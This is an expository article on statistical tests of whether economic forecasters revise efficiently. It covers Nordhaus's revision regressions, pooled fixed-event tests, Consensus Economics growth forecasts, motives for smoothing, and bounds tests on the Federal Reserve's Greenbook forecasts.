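Tests of weak efficiency avoid disputes over what forecasters knew, because they use only the forecasters' own past forecasts. William Nordhaus, the Yale University economist who introduced the concept, tested two of its consequences in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987): a forecast's error should be uncorrelated with all revisions up to that point, and each revision should be uncorrelated with all earlier revisions.

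*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus 1985), a working paper that became the 1987 article, linked the idea to efficient financial markets. Investors who expect a share to rise tomorrow buy it today, so the price rises at once and tomorrow's change becomes unpredictable. But nobody can buy a growth forecast that looks too low, so a forecaster can go on making predictable revisions for years.

### The regression

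Write rₜ for the newest revision and rₜ₋₁ for the one before it. Nordhaus's regression is

rₜ = a + λrₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where uₜ is the part that the previous revision cannot explain. Weak efficiency requires a and λ to be zero. A λ between zero and one indicates smoothing. A negative λ means that forecasters tend to take back part of their last revision.

The half-speed forecaster in the 400-cent market revises each month by half of the previous revision plus half of the new shock, so λ is 0.5. The first revision is s₁/2, with a variance of 25. The next is s₁/4 + s₂/2, and its covariance with the first is 12.5, which comes from the s₁ they share. Dividing 12.5 by 25 gives the same λ. Anyone who sees this forecaster go from 400 to 405 cents can therefore expect 407.5 next month. Isiklar, Lahiri and Loungani (2006), in *How quickly do forecasters incorporate news?*, quote Nordhaus's objection that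 if an outsider can accurately say "Your next forecast will be 2% lower than today's", the forecaster can surely do better.

The half-speed forecaster also fails the test on errors, with a slope of one. Each revision covers half the distance to the rational forecast and leaves the other half, so the expected error equals the last revision.

Smoothing is easier to detect in forecast revisions than in forecast errors. In month 1 the forecaster's error is s₁/2 + s₂ + s₃, and the predictable part, s₁/2, accounts for 11 per cent of its variance. In the month-2 revision, s₁/4 + s₂/2, the predictable part, s₁/4, accounts for 20 per cent. Shocks after month 2 add noise to the error but not to this revision, so the advantage of testing revisions grows with the horizon.

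### Fifty positive results out of 51

Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and the oil price. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of the 51 tests. If λ were zero and the tests were independent, this would be like getting 50 heads in 51 coin tosses. The tests can't have been fully independent, since a jump in the oil price changes forecasts of inflation, energy use and oil prices together. But when λ is zero, a regression with an intercept on a short series of n revisions underestimates λ by about 1/n on average, so chance should have produced slightly more negative results than positive ones.

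Nordhaus thought that forecasters cling to their view of the world. His explanation, for which he cited the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, was that "we tend to break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly" (quoted in Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2013, *Information Rigidities in Economic Growth Forecasts*).

Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had already studied about 1,200 revisions from 1978–82 by four major forecasters and the consensus. The forecasters absorbed news slowly and seemed to dislike "inconsistency", meaning large and rapid changes in a forecast. They also showed signs of moving towards the consensus. The revisions contain less information than 1,200 independent ones would, because most of them responded to the same few surprises, such as the second oil shock and a deep recession.

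Moving towards the consensus can be rational. A forecaster who learns from a newly published consensus that others expect lower growth has received news and should react to it. The movement is evidence of irrationality only if it continues for months after the forecaster could have seen the consensus.

### Too few revisions in one event

Twenty-four monthly forecasts of a single year's inflation give 23 revisions, and so 22 pairs of successive revisions. If the true λ is zero, its estimate has a standard error of about 1/√22, or 0.21, so the test rejects at the 5 per cent level only when the estimate is above about 0.45 or below about −0.45. Quarterly forecasts over the same two years give only six pairs and a standard error of about 0.4, so even the half-speed forecaster would usually pass the test.

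*Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) therefore pooled the revisions for several events in one regression. Ten years of such quarterly sequences would give 60 pairs and a standard error of about 0.13. Pooling assumes that λ is the same for every event. The researcher also has to allow for shared news, because a forecaster who revises this year's and next year's growth forecasts on the same day is usually reacting to the same news.

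Clements studied British forecasts by the National Institute of Economic and Social Research and found the opposite of smoothing. *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions* (Franses, Chang and McAleer, 2011) reports that λ averaged −0.41 for GDP and −0.23 for inflation, across five versions of the regression for each. Half of the ten estimates were significantly negative.

They say Clements reads a negative λ as a sign of efficient behaviour when there is no news. Suppose a forecaster raises a forecast on a hunch and then hears nothing to support it. Withdrawing the increase the next month is the right decision. But the sequence as a whole still fails weak efficiency, because an outsider could have predicted the withdrawal.

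Franses and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which every forecast is a hunch unrelated to the one before. Each revision is then the new hunch minus the old one, so if hunches have variance V, revisions have variance 2V and successive revisions have covariance −V. λ is therefore −V/2V = −0.5. Rounding has a similar but smaller effect, because a forecaster who rounds up this month will on average revise down by the same amount later.

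Clements also examined how weak efficiency relates to rationality when the loss is asymmetric and uncertainty changes over time. A forecaster who minds being too low more than being too high will rationally add a margin to the mean, and the margin will be larger when there is more uncertainty. In the 400-cent market, it might be 3 cents at the start, then 2, 1 and 0 as the shocks arrive. Each revision is then the new shock minus 1 cent, so the average revision is no longer zero, although λ still is. If uncertainty is high for some stretches of months and low for others, the margin will rise and fall with it, and λ can also differ from zero.

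### Three tests on fund managers' inflation forecasts

The Merrill Lynch survey of fund managers covers only seven Decembers, so it is a good case for pooling. Bakhshi and colleagues applied three efficiency tests to the average forecasts.

Bakhshi and colleagues first regressed forecast errors on the two previous revisions. With one constant for all seven years, the slopes were −0.16 and −0.20, with standard errors above 0.3, so there was no sign of inefficiency. With a separate constant for each year, the slopes were −0.48 and −0.38, and they were significant whichever standard errors were used. (The paper prints these slopes as positive because it measures errors as forecast minus outcome.) They considered the second regression more informative and concluded that there was some evidence of inefficiency.

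This evidence is weaker than it looks. All the forecasts of one December's inflation share the same outcome, so a separate constant for each year absorbs that outcome. The regression then relates the level of the forecast to its own recent revisions. A forecast that has just risen tends to be above its average for that event, however good the forecaster is. For a rational forecaster with two years of monthly forecasts, the expected slopes are about −0.45 and −0.4, close to those that Bakhshi and colleagues found. The single-year regressions have the same problem because they also have their own constants.

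The test on revisions was more reliable. With one constant for all events, the slopes on the two previous revisions were −0.06 and −0.13, both with standard errors of 0.13 after allowing for news that affects several forecasts at once. Using a separate constant for each event lowered both slopes by 0.04, which is about the downward bias expected with 23 revisions per event. For 1996 alone, the slopes were significantly negative, at −0.51 and −0.40. None of the seven years showed clear smoothing.

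Finally, they tested whether errors shrink as the date approaches. The average miss was about 0.2 percentage points one month ahead and grew by 0.03 points for every extra month, to almost 0.9 points at 23 months. But when they compared error variances at particular horizons, they could never reject the hypothesis that early forecasts were as accurate as late ones, because each variance came from only seven events.

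Bakhshi and colleagues do not regard the managers' tendency to overpredict inflation as proof of irrationality. Britain had left the European exchange rate mechanism in 1992 and changed how it controlled inflation. People who were learning sensibly about the new regime could have made forecasts that were too high for several years in a row.

### How long growth forecasts take to absorb news

Since 1989 the survey firm Consensus Economics has asked forecasters every month to predict GDP growth in the current year and the next, which gives 24 monthly forecasts of each year's growth. Isiklar and colleagues used the average forecasts for 18 industrialised countries up to June 2004.

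Average forecasts can show smoothing even when no individual forecaster smooths. Suppose that half the panel hears each month's news at once, the other half hears it a month late, and everyone reacts in full. The average revision is then half of this month's shock plus half of last month's, so λ is 0.5, as it is for the half-speed forecaster. But if each revision is regressed on the one two months before, the slope would be zero for this panel and 0.25 for the half-speed forecaster. Isiklar and colleagues therefore ran that regression. The pooled slope was 0.33, and they rejected efficiency in all 18 countries.

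They also counted the directions of revisions. In Canada, 84 upward revisions followed another upward revision three months earlier, compared with the 54.9 expected if directions were independent. For downward revisions, the numbers were 92 and 70.8. The runs of upward revisions may have come from growth in the 1990s repeatedly exceeding forecasts in a way nobody could have foreseen, but this would not explain the runs of downward revisions.

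To measure the delay, Isiklar and colleagues modelled the revisions for the seven largest economies together, with each country's revision depending on all seven countries' revisions over the previous three months. They then split the variance of the revisions into the part due to the current month's news and the part due to older news. In the United States, current news accounted for 73 per cent of the variance, and the previous month's news brought the total to 87 per cent. The total passed 90 per cent within two months in the United States, three in Japan, Canada and Italy, four in Britain and France, and five in Germany, where current news accounted for only 54 per cent.

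Isiklar and colleagues describe these figures as the time it takes to use 90 per cent of new information, but they measure shares of the variance of revisions, not shares of the news. The half-speed forecaster's revisions contain ½ of the current shock, ¼ of the previous one, ⅛ of the one before that, and so on. Squaring these weights gives variance shares of 75, 19 and 5 per cent. By this measure the forecaster has used 94 per cent of the information after one month, but the forecast has moved only three quarters of the way. The American forecasts look much like the half-speed forecaster's, and the delays elsewhere are probably longer than the reported figures.

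Forecasters were slow partly in responding to foreign news. American shocks accounted for 36 per cent of the variance of revisions to forecasts of Canadian growth, and German shocks accounted for 27 per cent in France. Forecasters in both countries could have done better by following news from their neighbours more closely.

Revisions to official data may explain another part. Isiklar and colleagues cite research by Jon Faust, John Rogers and Jonathan Wright, who found that official revisions to GDP were highly predictable in Britain, Italy and Japan, but less so in the United States. If first estimates are too low and are later revised up, forecasts that rely on them will be revised up too. But forecasters who know this should allow for it. The explanation also doesn't fit the ranking of countries very well, because Japan and Italy were among the faster ones.

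### The consensus and its members

Comparing individual forecasters with their average shows more about where the slowness comes from. The table gives λ for several kinds of panel in the invented market, after the forecasts have been running for a while.

| Behaviour of the panel | λ for one member | λ for the average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone absorbs the news at once | 0 | 0 |
| Half hear the news a month late and then react in full | 0 | 0.5 |
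| Everyone moves halfway to the rational forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everyone absorbs the news but adds fresh private noise as large as the news | −0.33 | 0 |
| Everyone moves twice as far as the news warrants and corrects it a month later | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, collected 188,639 individual growth forecasts for 36 countries from the same Consensus Economics survey. They regressed each three-month revision on the revision over the preceding three months. At the shortest horizon, λ was 0.40 for the average forecasts and 0.20 for the individual ones. The gap was wider in advanced economies, at 0.37 and 0.13. When they analysed countries separately, λ was larger for the average forecast in 29 of 31. Some estimates were negative in a few countries, including India, which they took as a sign that forecasters had overreacted and then backtracked.

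These results are hard to reconcile with Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis's theory of sticky information, in which people update rarely because gathering information takes time and effort, but update fully when they do. Without separate effects for each horizon, λ for the average forecast was about 0.5, which under this theory means that forecasters update about every six months. But between 80 and 90 per cent of them changed their forecast at least once in any three months. Dovern and colleagues put the interval implied by the individual data at about two months in *Why economic forecasts are slow to change*, a World Economic Forum summary for general readers. The theory also implies that an individual's successive revisions are uncorrelated, but they were correlated.

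Dovern and colleagues prefer the theory of noisy information, in which forecasters update all the time but from imperfect signals. This explains why individuals update often and why the average forecast adjusts slowly, but not why an individual's λ is 0.20. If forecasters weigh noisy signals correctly, their revisions cannot be predicted from what they already knew. Dovern and colleagues acknowledge that other factors must make individuals smooth their forecasts. Individuals may smooth even more than 0.20 suggests, since private noise and rounding push an individual's λ down.

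Other data on individual forecasts show less smoothing. Franses and colleagues cite a study of the seven largest economies by Dovern and Johannes Weisser, in which λ averaged 0.09 for GDP and was close to zero for inflation, industrial production and consumption.

Dovern and colleagues left out panellists' December 2008 forecasts of 2009 growth, made after the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Including them raised the estimated λ for advanced economies at the turn of the year above one, as if each downward revision should have led forecasters to expect an even larger one. All the countries were reacting to the same financial crisis, so their revisions are closer to one observation than to fourteen. Forecasters may have been slow to react, or the news may have kept getting worse.

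### Smoothing on purpose

A forecaster could also know the rational forecast and choose not to publish it. Suppose that they dislike revisions as well as errors and choose fₜ each month to minimise

E[(Y − fₜ)²] + c(fₜ − fₜ₋₁)²,

where c is the cost of a revision relative to the cost of an error. If mₜ is the conditional mean, the solution is

fₜ = (mₜ + cfₜ₋₁)/(1 + c).

When c is 1, the published forecast is halfway between last month's forecast and the mean, as it is for the half-speed forecaster. More generally, λ equals c/(1 + c). The formula assumes that the forecaster ignores the penalty for future revisions. A forecaster who considered it would choose a somewhat different speed.

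One plausible reason for disliking revisions is that users may have to change budgets or production plans every time the forecast moves. But if the forecaster smooths the forecast, users have to work out what was held back. If they receive the best forecast instead, they can decide for themselves how quickly to change their plans.

The other reason is reputation. Rational forecasts reverse direction often, and clients may mistake this for incompetence. If a shock of +10 cents is followed by one of −10, the rational forecasts are 410 and then 400, while the half-speed forecasts are 405 and 402.5. The half-speed forecaster looks steadier but is less accurate. Staying close to the consensus can also protect a reputation, because a forecaster who is wrong along with everyone else attracts less blame. But some forecasters make extreme predictions to attract attention, and if they then have to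 retreat, λ will be negative.

Nordhaus's regression cannot distinguish any of these motives from slowness. Franses and colleagues show why by splitting each forecast into a statistical model's prediction and the forecaster's own judgement. In their formula, λ depends on how much the judgement varies, how long it persists, and how it is related to current and past news, so different kinds of behaviour can produce the same λ. They propose estimating the model and the news separately and treating the rest of the forecast as judgement. A researcher could then see whether forecasters play down fresh news or exaggerate older news, but not why they do it.

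Dovern and colleagues report preliminary evidence that individual forecasters smooth their largest revisions less than their ordinary ones. Inattention to minor news fits this pattern better than the loss function above, which implies the same degree of smoothing for revisions of every size. It also fits better than the fear of large, rapid changes that Nordhaus and Durlauf suggested, which should lead to more smoothing of large revisions.

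Members of the Consensus Economics panel can see their competitors' forecasts from the month before, so they have some reason to worry about how their own will look. Forecasters who report anonymously, or only to a closed committee, have less reason to. If equally well-informed forecasters smoothed their forecasts in public but not in private, the most likely explanation would be concern for their reputations.

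## The Federal Reserve's staff forecasts, tested across all horizons at once

Before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, economists on the Federal Reserve's staff forecast output, inflation and unemployment for the current quarter and for up to nine quarters ahead. For decades the committee received these forecasts in a document called the Greenbook. *Outdated predictions and US monetary policy* (Seuri, 2016) dates the first Greenbook to June 1964. The staff dropped the name in 2010 but still make the forecasts, and the Federal Reserve publishes them about five years later.

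The staff therefore write for a few readers, who meet eight times a year and can compare each forecast with the last. If the staff smooth their revisions, they are not doing it to impress the public.

Patton and Timmermann compared six Greenbook forecasts of each quarter, the first made five quarters ahead and the last during the quarter itself. Most earlier researchers had tested one horizon at a time. Patton and Timmermann tested all six together, using the fact that if the forecasts are rational, the typical sizes of the errors, the revisions and the forecasts themselves can each change in only one direction as the horizon lengthens.

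### Five bounds

Y is the outcome, fₕ is the forecast made h quarters ahead, and eₕ = Y − fₕ is the forecast's error. The horizons s, m and l are short, medium and long.

| Quantity | Bound | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | E[eₛ²] ≤ E[eₗ²] | A forecaster can always repeat the old forecast, so new information cannot hurt on average |
| Squared revision | E[(fₛ − fₘ)²] ≤ E[(fₛ − fₗ)²] | The longer span contains all the news of the shorter one |
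| Variance of the forecast | V(fₛ) ≥ V(fₗ) | Forecasts differ more from quarter to quarter when the forecaster knows more about each quarter |
| Covariance of forecast and outcome | Cov(fₛ, Y) ≥ Cov(fₗ, Y) | For a rational forecast, this covariance equals the variance of the forecast |
| Variance of a revision | V(fₛ − fₗ) ≤ 2Cov(Y, fₛ − fₗ) | Large revisions make sense only if the outcome tends to go the same way |

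The limit on the variance of a revision, which Patton and Timmermann call the covariance bound, is the least obvious. Write d for the revision fₛ − fₗ. The newer error is the older error minus the revision, so

E[eₛ²] = E[eₗ²] − 2E[eₗd] + E[d²].

The newer forecast must be at least as accurate as the older one, which requires E[d²] ≤ 2E[eₗd], where d is the revision and eₗ is the older forecast's error. Rational revisions are uncorrelated with the older forecast, so Y can replace eₗ, which gives the bound E[d²] ≤ 2E[Yd].

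A rational forecaster is well inside the bound, because the covariance of a rational revision with the outcome equals the revision's variance. If a forecaster revises by k times as much as the news warrants, the variance of the revision is k² times the rational one and its covariance with the outcome is k times the rational one, so the forecaster breaks the bound only when k is greater than 2. The bound therefore detects severe overreaction, or revisions that are mostly noise, but allows smaller errors.

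The bounds test does not detect smoothing. The half-speed forecaster in the 400-cent market, who moves halfway to the rational forecast each month, satisfies all five bounds because their errors shrink, their forecasts vary more each month, and their revisions are small compared with how much they reveal about the price.

The six forecasts must all be of the same quarters, for the same reason that fixed-event forecasts suit Nordhaus's test. American output became much steadier around 1984, so even a perfect forecaster working in 1982 might expect a bigger error for 1983 than for 1985, although 1985 is further away. Comparing forecasts of the same quarter removes this problem. The committee's meetings also don't fall at regular points in the quarter, so a forecast labelled "one quarter ahead" may be made one, two or three months ahead. Patton and Timmermann prove that the bounds still hold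 if every short-horizon forecast is paired with a longer-horizon one and the timing is unrelated to the errors.

### One regression for all the revisions

Patton and Timmermann also propose what they call the optimal revision regression. It starts from the identity that the latest forecast is the earliest one plus all the revisions in between. A Mincer-Zarnowitz regression of the outcome on the latest forecast forces all these pieces to share one slope. The new regression gives each piece its own:

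Y = α + β₀f₅ + β₁(f₄ − f₅) + β₂(f₃ − f₄) + … + β₅(f₀ − f₁) + u.

Rationality requires α to be zero and all six slopes to be one. A slope above one means the staff made that revision too small, and a slope below one means they made it too large.

This regression does detect the half-speed forecaster. With the price measured from its starting point of 400, the slopes on the three monthly revisions are 1, 1 and 2. The latest revision has a slope of 2 because the forecaster always has as much left to add as they just added. The older revisions have slopes of 1 because they need no correction once the forecaster has published the next forecast.

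First estimates of output growth are noisy, so researchers can again use the latest forecast, f₀, in place of the outcome. In the regression, they make f₀ the dependent variable and drop the last revision from the regressors. The same substitution works in the covariance bound and in the bound on the covariance of forecast and outcome. The bounds on forecast variance and squared revisions don't use the outcome. Without the outcome, these tests show only whether the forecasts are consistent with one another.

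### A wrong model that passes the usual test

A careful forecaster can break the bounds by using the wrong model. Patton and Timmermann give the example of a series, measured from its mean, that follows a second-order autoregression:

Yₜ = 0.1Yₜ₋₁ + 0.8Yₜ₋₂ + εₜ.

Each value depends weakly on the previous one and strongly on the one before that. The correlation between neighbouring values is 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, and between values two quarters apart it is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.85.

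Now suppose that a forecaster uses only the latest value and fits a separate regression for each horizon. The forecast is then 0.5 times the latest value for one quarter ahead and 0.85 times the latest value for two. Both forecasts pass a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, with a slope of one. But the mean squared error is 0.75 of the variance of the series at one quarter and only 0.28 at two, so the forecasts are much more accurate at the longer horizon. The variance of the forecasts also rises with the horizon, from 0.25 to 0.72 of the variance of the series, when it should not. The forecaster could do better by keeping the two-quarter forecast when the next quarter arrives, instead of replacing it with a new one-quarter forecast.

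The forecaster could instead apply the one-quarter model repeatedly, which gives a two-quarter forecast of 0.25 times the latest value. All the forecasts then come from a single model, but the mean squared errors are 0.75 at one quarter and 0.64 at two, still in the wrong order. The fault also appears in the revisions, which can be checked without data on outcomes. The mean squared revision is 0.19 of the variance of the series between the two-quarter and one-quarter forecasts, but only 0.16 between the three-quarter and one-quarter forecasts, even though the longer span should contain more news. In this version the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is one only at the one-quarter horizon and is 3.4 at two quarters, so a researcher who checked both horizons would also find the fault by the older method.

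### Testing several inequalities together

Squared errors at six horizons give five differences between neighbouring horizons. If the forecasts are rational, none of the true differences is negative, but in a short sample some of the estimates will be negative by chance. Patton and Timmermann therefore judge the five estimates together, using a method that Frank Wolak developed in the 1980s.

If none of the five estimated differences is negative, there is no evidence against rationality. If some are negative, the researcher measures how far the set of estimates lies from the nearest set with no negative numbers, giving more weight to the differences estimated most precisely. The critical value is calculated for the hardest case for the test, in which all the true differences are exactly zero. Anything from none to five of the estimates could then be negative by chance. Each possible number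 has its own chi-squared distribution, and the critical value comes from a mixture of these distributions, weighted by the probability of each number.

With only one inequality, a researcher testing at the 10 per cent level rejects rationality if the difference has the wrong sign and is more than 1.28 standard errors from zero. If forecasts improve as the date approaches, the true difference is positive and sampling error seldom makes the estimate negative, so the researcher will wrongly reject less than 10 per cent of the time.

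### How the tests perform in 100 quarters

Patton and Timmermann ran 1,000 simulations of 100 quarters each. The artificial series resembled American consumer price inflation, and half of each quarter's deviation from the mean carried over to the next. They tested at the 10 per cent level, so a good test should reject rational forecasts about 10 per cent of the time. They also added random noise to the forecasts, either in equal amounts at every horizon or in amounts that rose from zero as the horizon lengthened. The table shows the percentage of simulations in which they rejected rationality, with four horizons and an accurately measured outcome.

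| Test | Rational forecasts | Equal noise | Growing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Squared revision | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Variance of the forecast | 2 | 6 | 45 |
| Covariance of forecast and outcome | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Covariance bound | 1 | 83 | 16 |
| Covariance bound, shortest forecast as outcome | 4 | 99 | 73 |
| Optimal revision regression | 10 | 100 | 11 |
| Optimal revision regression, shortest forecast as outcome | 11 | 100 | 66 |

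Four of the five bounds were nearly useless for detecting noise of the same size at every horizon. Such noise raises all the mean squared errors equally and leaves their order unchanged. The covariance bound detected it in 72 to 99 per cent of simulations, depending on the number of horizons, the measurement error and the choice of outcome. Noise makes revisions larger without making them more closely related to the outcome. In these simulations, the variance of the revision from two quarters ahead to one was about 1.6 times the variance of inflation, while twice the revision's covariance with inflation was only about 0.4 times the variance of inflation.

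When noise grows with the horizon, the early forecasts are the least accurate, as they would be if the forecasts were rational. The squared-error test therefore almost never rejected rationality. The test on forecast variance works much better because the noise makes the early forecasts vary too much. It rejected rationality 45 per cent of the time with four horizons and every time with eight.

Combining the older regressions caused the opposite problem, too many false rejections. When Patton and Timmermann estimated Mincer-Zarnowitz regressions for all horizons as one system, they rejected perfectly rational forecasts 29 to 33 per cent of the time with four horizons and 84 to 92 per cent with eight. The system has two coefficients per horizon, and the researcher must estimate how all the overlapping errors are related from 100 quarters of data. Running the regressions separately, with a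 stricter significance threshold for each, reduced false rejections to 12 to 22 per cent. The optimal revision regression produced them 9 to 12 per cent of the time.

All the faulty forecasters in these simulations made noisy forecasts, and none smoothed them. The rejection rates therefore do not show how the tests would rank against forecasters who revise too slowly, and the covariance bound would do badly against them.

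### The Greenbook from 1981 to 2000

Patton and Timmermann tested forecasts of real output growth, consumer price inflation and GDP deflator inflation. They had complete sets of six forecasts for 79 quarters, from the second quarter of 1981 to the end of 2000. The table gives p-values, each the probability of a result at least as bad as the one observed if the forecasts were rational. Values below 0.10 are in bold.

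| Test | Output growth | GDP deflator | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.591 | 0.966 | 0.639 |
| Squared revision | **0.089** | 0.938 | 0.620 |
| Variance of the forecast | 0.916 | **0.026** | 0.719 |
| Covariance of forecast and outcome | 0.879 | **0.057** | 0.991 |
| The same, shortest forecast as outcome | 0.807 | **0.075** | 0.772 |
| Covariance bound | 0.560 | **0.000** | **0.009** |
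| The same, shortest forecast as outcome | 0.206 | **0.010** | 0.656 |
| Mincer-Zarnowitz, shortest horizon | 0.245 | 0.313 | 0.699 |
| Optimal revision regression | 0.709 | **0.000** | **0.001** |
| The same, shortest forecast as outcome | **0.000** | **0.009** | **0.022** |

Twelve of the 30 p-values are below 0.10, compared with about three expected by chance if all the forecasts were rational. The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression at the shortest horizon, used alone, would not have rejected rationality for any of the three series. After allowing for the number of tests, Patton and Timmermann still rejected rationality for each series at the 5 per cent level.

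For output growth, the two rejections came from tests that use only the forecasts. The staff made their largest revisions to their growth forecasts close to the quarter itself, so the mean squared revision was very high at one quarter and lower at longer horizons. Growth is so volatile, and first estimates of it are so rough, that tests that compare forecasts with outcomes could easily miss such an inconsistency.

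The deflator forecasts did worst. Their variance rose with the horizon, when it should have fallen, and their covariance with the outcome was mostly flat. These failures probably have one cause, which is that the tests are very sensitive to the average level of the forecasts. They are sensitive because Patton and Timmermann used average squares and products in place of variances and covariances, a convenient substitution that is correct if revisions average zero, as rationality requires. Suppose that inflation averages 3 per cent and the staff on average revise their forecasts down by 0.1 points. The right-hand side of the covariance bound, which is twice the average product of inflation and the revision, then falls by 0.6. Adding that much to the left-hand side would take a typical revision of nearly 0.8 points. A few years of expecting too much inflation and then lowering the forecast could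 break the covariance bound, and also the bounds on forecast variance and on covariance with the outcome.

The sample begins in such a period, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker was bringing inflation down. Patton and Timmermann repeated the tests on 89 quarters, keeping every available forecast even for quarters without all six. Three of the five bound violations for the deflator disappeared. A new one appeared for consumer prices, where the p-value for squared errors fell from 0.639 to 0.000. The results from this second sample are harder to interpret because the horizons no longer cover the same quarters. The extra short-horizon forecasts come from the volatile early years and the extra long-horizon forecasts from the calm final years, so even rational forecasts could break the bounds.

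### Rationality that comes and goes

*Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2014) starts from an influential finding from 2000 by Christina Romer and David Romer, who found no evidence that the staff's inflation forecasts were irrational. But a plot of the forecasts against the outcomes shows long runs of errors in the same direction. The staff forecast too little inflation in the 1970s, when oil prices repeatedly jumped, and too much in the 1980s and 1990s. These biases roughly cancel over the whole period, so a test on the full sample finds no bias.

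Rossi and Sekhposyan regressed the forecast error on a constant and the forecast in a window of 60 quarters, moved the window forward one quarter at a time, and recorded the test statistic for each window. They then compared the largest statistic with a critical value that allows for the search across all windows. They call this the Fluctuation Rationality test.

The ordinary test did not reject rationality for the staff's forecasts of the deflator from 1968 to 2008. Its statistics at the six horizons were between 0.04 and 1.02, and rejection at the 5 per cent level requires about 6. In the moving windows, the largest statistics were between 38 and 77, against critical values of about 11 to 13, so Rossi and Sekhposyan rejected rationality at every horizon, including the current quarter. The statistics peaked in windows ending around the beginning and end of the 1990s and around 2005. A window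 that ends in 1990 begins in 1975, so many of the errors behind a peak occurred well before the window's end date. When Rossi and Sekhposyan shortened the window to 25 quarters, they also rejected rationality in the 1970s.

The moving-window test is less likely than the ordinary test to detect a constant bias, because it uses fewer observations. In one simulation, it detected a constant bias 57 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the ordinary test. When the bias changed direction partway through, the moving-window test detected it 19 per cent of the time and the ordinary test only 0.3 per cent.

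The size of the statistics may be partly due to overlapping errors. Rossi and Sekhposyan's correction for correlation between neighbouring errors covers only three or four quarters, while forecasts made five quarters ahead share shocks over a longer span. Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, since they also rejected rationality for the current quarter, where the overlap is small.

It is harder to decide whether forecasters who erred in the same direction for ten years were irrational. Like the British fund managers after 1992, they may have been learning sensibly about a new regime, as Rossi and Sekhposyan acknowledge. Nobody in 1975 could have used the bias measured over 1975–90 to correct a forecast. A fairer test would check whether the errors up to 1985, say, could have improved the forecasts for 1986.

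Forecasts can fail a rationality test and still be the best available. Rossi and Sekhposyan report that the staff's mean squared error four quarters ahead was 2.64, compared with 4.13 for the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. When they used both forecasts to predict inflation, the Greenbook forecast added useful information, though its advantage faded after about 2003.

### Forecasts that assume an interest rate

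All these tests treat the Greenbook figures as the staff's best guess of what will happen, but the staff often base their forecasts on an assumption about the interest rate the committee will choose. Patton and Timmermann credit Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright with showing that standard tests can reject rationality too often or too rarely in that case, and they do not resolve the problem.

Suppose the staff assume an unchanged interest rate and forecast inflation of 5 per cent. The committee responds by raising the rate, and inflation turns out to be 4 per cent. Anyone who knew how the committee behaves could have predicted the error of −1 point. Yet the staff may have given an excellent answer to the committee's question, which was what would happen if it left the rate unchanged.

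An assumed interest-rate path of this kind should make long-horizon forecasts too extreme, because it leaves out the committee's efforts to stabilize inflation. Their variance would then be too high, as it was for the deflator. The assumption should have little effect on short-horizon forecasts, since interest rates take time to affect prices. But Rossi and Sekhposyan also rejected rationality for the current quarter. The assumed path may therefore explain part of the failures at four or five quarters ahead, but almost none of those for the current quarter.

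### Smoothing for a closed committee

Economists have also disagreed about whether the staff smooth their forecasts. Scotese (1994), in *Forecast Smoothing and the Optimal Under-Utilization of Information at the Federal-Reserve*, argued that the staff might have good reason to smooth in order to protect their reputation, so evidence of inefficient forecasts may only show that economists have misunderstood what the forecaster wants. Committee members could take a volatile forecast as a sign that the staff are unreliable.

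Scotese tested the staff's forecasts of output and inflation. According to Seuri, Scotese found some evidence of smoothing in the output forecasts by comparing the staff's revisions with those of a statistical model that forecasts several series from their joint past. If the model reacts too strongly to each new figure, sensible revisions by the staff will look too slow.

Messina, Sinclair and Stekler (2014), in *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?*, found the opposite using Nordhaus's regression of forecast errors on the latest revision. They ran it on 1975–2008 forecasts of output growth, unemployment, the deflator and consumer prices, at four horizons each, which gave 16 slopes. Smoothing would make the slopes positive, but none was significantly positive and four were significantly negative. For growth one quarter ahead, the slope was −0.53, which means the staff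 should have revised only about half as far as they did.

Messina and colleagues also found that the staff badly overestimated growth in recessions. Four quarters ahead, the errors (actual growth minus forecast growth) were 3.4 percentage points lower in recession quarters than in other quarters, at an annual rate. The staff could not have used this to improve their forecasts, since nobody knew a year ahead which quarters would fall in a recession.

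The same regression gave slopes of 0.39 to 0.53 for the median unemployment forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a clear sign of slow adjustment, and slopes close to zero for the staff's unemployment forecasts. This difference is weak evidence that private forecasters smooth their forecasts to protect their reputations while the staff do not, because the survey's members answer anonymously, and a median of many forecasts can adjust slowly even when no individual forecaster does.

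Seuri tested whether the committee corrects for smoothing by its staff. If the staff move only halfway to their best forecast, the committee can recover that forecast by doubling the new one and subtracting the old one. For a given new forecast, a higher old forecast should then lead to a lower interest rate. Over 381 meetings between 1967 and 2007, a forecast of current-quarter growth that was one point higher went with an interest rate 0.17 points higher, and a one-point higher forecast of the same quarter at the previous meeting went with a rate 0.14 points lower. Seuri takes this as evidence that the committee knows how its staff smooth. However, a committee that had already acted on the old forecast would respond mainly to the change since then, which would give coefficients of roughly equal size and opposite sign whether or not anyone smoothed.

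### Forecasts that are not means

Patton and Timmermann's bounds hold whenever the best forecast is the conditional mean, and this covers more than squared error. For any strictly convex function φ, a forecaster who minimises

φ(Y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(Y − f)

will also report the mean. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error, and other choices make errors in one direction costlier than in the other. Asymmetric loss is therefore not always an excuse for failing the tests.

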